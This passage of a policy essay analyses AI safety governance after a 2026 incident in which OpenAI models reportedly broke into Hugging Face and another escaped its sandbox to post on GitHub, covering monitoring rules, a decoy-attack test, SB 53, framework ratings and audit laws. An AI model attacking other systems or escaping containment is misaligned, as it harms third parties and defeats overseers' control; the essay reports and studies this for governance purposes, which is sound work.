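In its statement of 18 August, OpenAI gave both the incident and Astra as reasons for slowing down. It had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI also described new rules for monitoring:

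- Automated monitors watch all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.
- OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitors surface something worrying.
- For the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and are otherwise expected to pause the activity.

These pauses delayed OpenAI's work on its most valuable models, which makes Astra the best example so far of a company restraining itself after a model approached one of its thresholds. It is hard to say how much of the restraint was due to the framework, since OpenAI had begun tightening its controls right after the incident. OpenAI also wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", in effect admitting that the existing text did not cover enough.

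OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical, the first model to receive that designation. OpenAI had restarted the large training run four days earlier. It had also built a test from the July failure, in which a model could attack decoy targets instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. Future system cards can report this figure, but OpenAI devised the test only after a model had attacked a real company.

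Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, read the August statement as announcing a new framework, though OpenAI had promised to "evolve" the old one. On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said it was working on a framework to codify this. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which explains its safeguards, starting with the research stage and including incident response and disclosure. OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised Preparedness Framework by early December.

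Who would apply one is also disputed. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists.

### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the proposal would require developers to monitor these models for behaviour that might breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential data. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

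This definition fits the July incident closely and does not depend on anyone being hurt. But it might not cover a model that escapes its sandbox without breaking into anything else. OpenAI had disclosed such a case the day before it admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. In that case, a model escaped and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. The proposal also centres on monitoring, whereas Hugging Face's chief executive had asked on 3 August for the law to force companies to disclose attacks by their agents.

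Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, suspected that stricter rules would help OpenAI keep its lead. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that he expected newer developers to struggle with the cost of extra staff and monitoring. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing being monitored, or $20 million for every $100 million. OpenAI made the same argument about costs in 2025, when it was lobbying for fewer state rules: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

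The suspicion is plausible, but the effect on start-ups would depend on whom the new duty covered. If it applied only to large developers, as most of SB 53's duties do, the burden would fall on OpenAI's large competitors, whose models can also escape. Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own within days of OpenAI's. Kimura accepts that the protections may be necessary even if OpenAI would profit from them.

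OpenAI made its request in the last days of California's legislative session, and there is no sign that the legislature adopted it. The law's own update procedure would not help much because it does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident. It requires the Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer.

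### Did the documents at least supply a standard?

A defender of safety documents could reply that they gave everyone the terms to describe the failure. OpenAI had named the danger in its Preparedness Framework more than a year earlier, so it could hardly call a sandbox escape unimaginable. Outsiders could use the framework's "High" and "Critical" levels to ask how OpenAI had rated the July models. OpenAI also promised to review the incident with its Safety Advisory Group under the framework.

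The reply is right about the danger. A lawyer could start with the framework to show that OpenAI should have expected such an escape, and California does allege that the attack was foreseeable. But foreseeing a danger is different from promising to act on it, and the Preparedness Framework contained no clear commitment about hacking tests of a High model with its filters off that OpenAI could be shown to have broken. The fifteen attorneys general did not use the framework's terms. They accused OpenAI of acting "without reasonable controls or oversight", which is close to the ordinary legal language of negligence.

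The monitoring rules of 18 August are much closer to a usable standard. If they had been in OpenAI's compliance framework in July, California's attorney general could have asked when the first alert came and when staff paused the test, and compared the times. OpenAI published the rules in a blog post instead. It can be penalised under SB 53 for describing them falsely, but it has not legally bound itself to follow them.

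## Ratings and audits: attempts to settle one reading

A company that publishes a safety framework usually also decides what the framework means. Outsiders have tried to change this by scoring frameworks against fixed criteria and by asking auditors to check whether companies follow them. Raters need only the published text, but nobody has to accept their scores. Auditors can see more if the company gives them access, either voluntarily or because a law requires it.

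### Sixty-five criteria

SaferAI, a French non-profit, produced the most detailed scores. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the frameworks of twelve companies that had accepted the Seoul commitments. They adapted 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and sorted them into four groups:

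- Risk identification covers which dangers a company looks for, and how it thinks a model's abilities could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company accepts and what it measures to stay within that limit.
- Risk treatment covers the safeguards and how the company checks that they work.
- Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and what outsiders learn.

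Each group counts for a quarter of the overall score. Within a group, the researchers weighted the criteria by how important they considered each one. A company scores 0% on a criterion if its framework does not mention the subject, 25% if it gives limited information, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Scores of 10%, 75% and 90% are also possible. The researchers published a score, their reasons and suggested improvements for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion.

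Under criterion 2.1.1.1, for example, raters check whether a company has defined, at least in words, the most risk it is willing to accept in each area. The limit could be an amount of economic damage for hacking, a number of deaths for biological weapons, or a described scenario. A company that writes only that it keeps risks at "acceptable levels" might get 10%, because it acknowledges a limit without stating it. A company that gives a number of deaths for biological weapons but no limit for hacking might get 50%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining the risk they would tolerate, often because they relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.

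The table gives the results for eight of the twelve companies. The last row shows what a company would score if, for each criterion, it adopted the best provision that any of the twelve had.

| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
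| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best provisions combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The researchers deliberately chose a demanding standard, and they accept that low scores may be natural in a young field. The last row is their best answer to companies that find the standard unrealistic, since each of those provisions already exists in some company's framework.

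The ranking depends partly on the weights. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point because of its high governance score. Averaging only the other three groups would put OpenAI ahead by about 33% to 29%. Neither average is the correct one. A rater has reason to count governance heavily if they think good rules are worthless without someone to enforce them, but may prefer to leave it out if they doubt that a named officer will restrain a company.

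Stelling and colleagues give less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". This works much like reading an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, because a company gains nothing by leaving its promise open. They found that most frameworks left companies discretion over the most important decisions, such as pausing development, and that it was often unclear who had the final say. They concluded that the frameworks may work better for helping companies improve their own risk management than for holding them to account.

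The scores measure what companies wrote, which can differ from what they do. A company could score well for setting a threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model. It could also score poorly because it does not describe its strong safeguards. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking.

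The raters also had to choose which text to score, and for Anthropic they chose version 2.2 of the voluntary scaling policy because they considered it more comprehensive than the compliance framework. Anthropic's 34% is therefore the score of a policy that the company replaced in February 2026 and had not designated as its framework under SB 53. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third. The researchers disclosed this, and anyone can check their reasons for G42's scores, but a rater without that connection would have been preferable.

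### Raters who disagree

METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers the same twelve companies but gives no scores. It quotes their frameworks side by side under headings such as capability thresholds, security and the conditions for halting deployment or development. A reader could conclude that the industry broadly agrees a company should stop when its safeguards are inadequate. Stelling and colleagues read many of the same passages and saw companies reserving the right not to stop. METR recorded whether a framework covered a subject, whereas SaferAI judged how firmly the company committed itself.

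Other raters look beyond the frameworks. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts grades companies on their conduct and research as well as their policies. In the summer of 2025, it gave Google DeepMind a C− and Meta a D. AI Lab Watch, a website that rates developers, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI, however, scores Meta slightly higher because its framework describes threat scenarios and monitoring after release more explicitly, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary".

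Stelling and colleagues argue, fairly, that these ratings complement each other because they measure different things. But a minister who wants to know which of the two companies is more careful would still get conflicting answers. The raters agree more about changes over time. The 2026 AI Safety Index found that companies had weakened their pledges to pause, and SaferAI found that some had weakened commitments without a clear justification. Comparing two versions of one company's promise takes less judgement than comparing two companies, because readers can see what was removed from the text.

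No one yet knows how much safer a better framework makes a company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than a hundred experts led by Yoshua Bengio, concluded that evidence of how well such measures work in practice remains limited. A company that raised its score from 18% to 54% would have made clearer promises, and outsiders could more easily tell when it broke them. The idea that it would also have fewer accidents is an assumption, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge.

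### Illinois, New York and the White House

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of large AI developers. Its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026. Apart from the audit requirement, the act closely follows the laws of California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires published frameworks but no audit. The law firm Akerman notes that New York, like California, has no clear way to verify compliance. New York is, however, setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

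On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary two-page agreement, with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

| | Illinois | New York | White House Accord |
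|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor? | The developer | No audit required; the developer chooses any outside assessors | The developer |
| Against what standard? | The law, including the duty to follow the developer's own framework | None for outside assessors | Whether the developer's controls are "operating as intended" |
| With what access? | All materials reasonably necessary, without redactions | Whatever the developer allows | Not specified |
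| Who sees the result? | The public and state officials, with redactions | The public sees what the developer publishes | A committee of the developer's board |
| When? | Every year from 2028 | – | Hire by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version passed by the first chamber, requires an auditor to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. Because the law also obliges a developer to follow its own framework, the auditor must decide what the framework means. Only the Illinois attorney general can seek penalties, which can reach $3 million per violation, and the auditor's report could be used as evidence. California's legislators had removed a similar audit requirement from SB 53.

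A developer can restrict how the auditor works, for instance by banning copies or requiring the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy, under much the same redaction rules as in SB 53. The engrossed bill entitles the attorney general to see the report only "with redactions". Yet it exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters seem to have expected officials to hold some. If the attorney general cannot insist on the full text, the state could learn that a company deviated from its framework without learning how.

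The accord is looser on every point. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes wording that requires each company to partner with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The two roles can be quite different. An auditor might check that a monitoring system sends alerts to the right people, while an evaluator might try to get a model past the monitor. The company also sets the auditor's standard, because a control operates "as intended" if it does what the company designed it to do. A filter designed to block only the crudest requests would therefore pass the audit.

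*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the White House published for these commitments in early December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due a month later, so companies will hire auditors before they finish writing what the auditors are to check. Companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by 31 January. The new list mentions only an auditor, but Anthropic and others may reasonably assume that an evaluator still counts.

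### Who the auditor works for

Both Illinois and the accord let a company choose its own auditor. The engrossed Illinois bill adds that the company and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and that payment cannot depend on the findings. But a developer could still replace an auditor who read its framework strictly, and auditors would know this. Sweden avoids the problem in archaeology, where the land developer pays for an excavation but a county board selects the archaeologists. Illinois could likewise have a state agency assign auditors and charge AI developers for the audits.

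More than a hundred people who evaluate AI models signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter calling for stricter conditions for evaluators who work inside a company. The signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control, disclose what access they had, and have no other significant business with the company. They also want each company to use several organisations and let them say where their conclusions differ. That last condition fits the evidence from the ratings, since careful readers of the same framework can disagree and a single auditor's verdict would hide that disagreement.

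Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) appeared on the same day as the letter. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. Accenture's staff are to test models and safeguards from inside Anthropic, and embedded evaluators in general can verify whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, and in December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to bring Claude to Accenture's clients. By the forum's standard this looks like a conflict of interest. The Illinois audit rule is less clear and, like the frameworks whose meaning audits are supposed to settle, can be read in more than one way, because a "financial interest in the other party" could mean owning shares or could extend to a profitable partnership.

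In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic similarly writes that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR, which has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, fits these independence criteria better than Accenture. Anthropic named it as another evaluator with access like an employee's and said it would publish its results. Anthropic conceded in September that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way of funding them.

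In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's arrangement will provide meaningful oversight. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) finds a "giant loophole" in the White House Accord and asks who audits the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain if auditors had to be accredited. The question is still a good one, because AI auditors have no established equivalent of the professional bodies that can discipline financial auditors or the regulators that inspect their work.

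### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Two reports from November 2026 disagree about how much of this a government should decide. The Carnegie report on SB 53 defends the approach in its title, "trust but verify". Ziosi and colleagues argue that legislators who act early may entrench bad rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies, which have most of the expertise, disclose evidence that can inform later laws. The report calls the law a first step and says California still has to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

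A committee of British MPs wants the government to make more of the decisions about AI safety. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of independent verification of safety claims, of power to restrict or halt a release, and of any definition of acceptable harm. Companies cooperate with the AI Security Institute voluntarily. The committee points out that this guarantees neither access to a model before release nor any action when the institute and the company disagree about the model's safety.

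The committee writes that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". This addresses the weakness that Stelling and colleagues found in all twelve frameworks. An auditor cannot check whether a company stayed within its limit if nobody has set one. Under the Carnegie approach, California would first collect evidence on how companies set their limits. That is sensible while officials know little, but companies would meanwhile keep deciding how many deaths are too many, and most have not given a clear answer.

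The committee has more authority than the parliamentarians who wrote to Google DeepMind in 2025, because it can summon witnesses and the government is expected to reply to its recommendations. But it cannot make the government adopt them, and it acknowledges that most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Britain would have more influence over these developers' sales to British customers than over how they train and test their models.

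### Auditing the paperwork

Michael Power, a professor of accounting in London, would expect little from any of these audits. *The Audit Society* (1997) examined how auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and environmental protection. Inspecting the work itself is expensive and needs expertise, so auditors tend to examine an organisation's systems for controlling its work. The organisation responds by producing records that are easy to audit. Everyone is reassured, but the work may be no better, and staff may spend less time on it. When something goes wrong, people usually blame the particular audit and ask for more auditing.

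The White House Accord fits this description closely, because it has outsiders assess whether a company's own controls, monitoring and detection are working as intended. Before July 2026, OpenAI's monitoring concentrated on internal deployments and its largest training runs. If OpenAI intended that focus, an auditor could have approved the monitoring while OpenAI's models were breaking into Hugging Face.

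But some serious failures occur because a company doesn't do what its documents say, and even a routine audit can find those. Anthropic believed for 11 months that its filters against biological weapons covered its contractors' conversations with Claude. An auditor who checked a sample of those conversations for the filters would probably have noticed that they were missing. Evaluators with access to models and internal data can go further, as METR did when it made its own measurement of Anthropic's rate of progress. Power's argument is compatible with a law that requires auditors to run tests as well as read procedures.

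Illinois does not clearly require this. An auditor there must assess "internal controls", but could do so by interviewing managers or by trying to defeat the controls. The bill refers auditors to generally accepted standards and best practices, but Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Much will therefore depend on what the first auditors choose to do. Power's objection seems right about the accord as written, but mostly wrong about evaluators with deep access.

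### When a company's procedure becomes the law

The sociologist Lauren Edelman raised a different problem, that organisations help to create the meaning of the laws that are supposed to govern them. She called this legal endogeneity. In her account of American employment discrimination law, legislators ban discrimination without specifying what an employer must do. Employers respond with written policies, training and grievance procedures, which personnel managers and lawyers spread from firm to firm until they are standard among respectable employers. Judges then begin to treat the procedures as evidence of compliance, without asking whether they work.

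Edelman and several colleagues tested this on about a thousand federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 in *When Organizations Rule* (2011). Over that period, judges became more likely to defer to employers' procedures without examining whether those procedures were adequate. In 1998, the Supreme Court allowed employers to defend themselves against some harassment claims by showing that they had taken reasonable care, for instance by having a complaints procedure, and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use it.

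Frontier AI law has already gone through the early steps. Companies invented safety frameworks, and California, New York and Illinois made them compulsory while leaving most of the content to the companies. The Illinois bill requires a framework to describe how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". The companies that signed the accord have agreed to meet regularly to establish such practices, and the accord suggests that legislators may turn its measures into law. People also move between these groups. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives SB 53 incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. They may have excellent reasons, and the state needs their knowledge, but these moves also spread one profession's idea of good practice.

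Audits could make the problem worse, because a company in court could use a clean report to argue that it had done everything anyone could expect. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

Borrowing from companies is arguably unavoidable at first, because in 2025 no legislature knew enough to write a good test for dangerous hacking ability. Some company procedures are probably worth copying. Edelman complained that judges stopped checking procedures, but she did not claim that every procedure was empty. An audit that lists each deviation gives judges something to check, which the employers in her study seldom had to provide.

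This reply works only if audits sometimes find against the company that pays for them and officials can read the reasons. Edelman's objection is strongest where a company writes the standard, selects the auditor and receives the report, as under the accord. Illinois at least requires publication. Legislators could weaken the objection further by setting some limits themselves, as the British committee proposes, and by making a clean audit evidence of compliance but not a defence.
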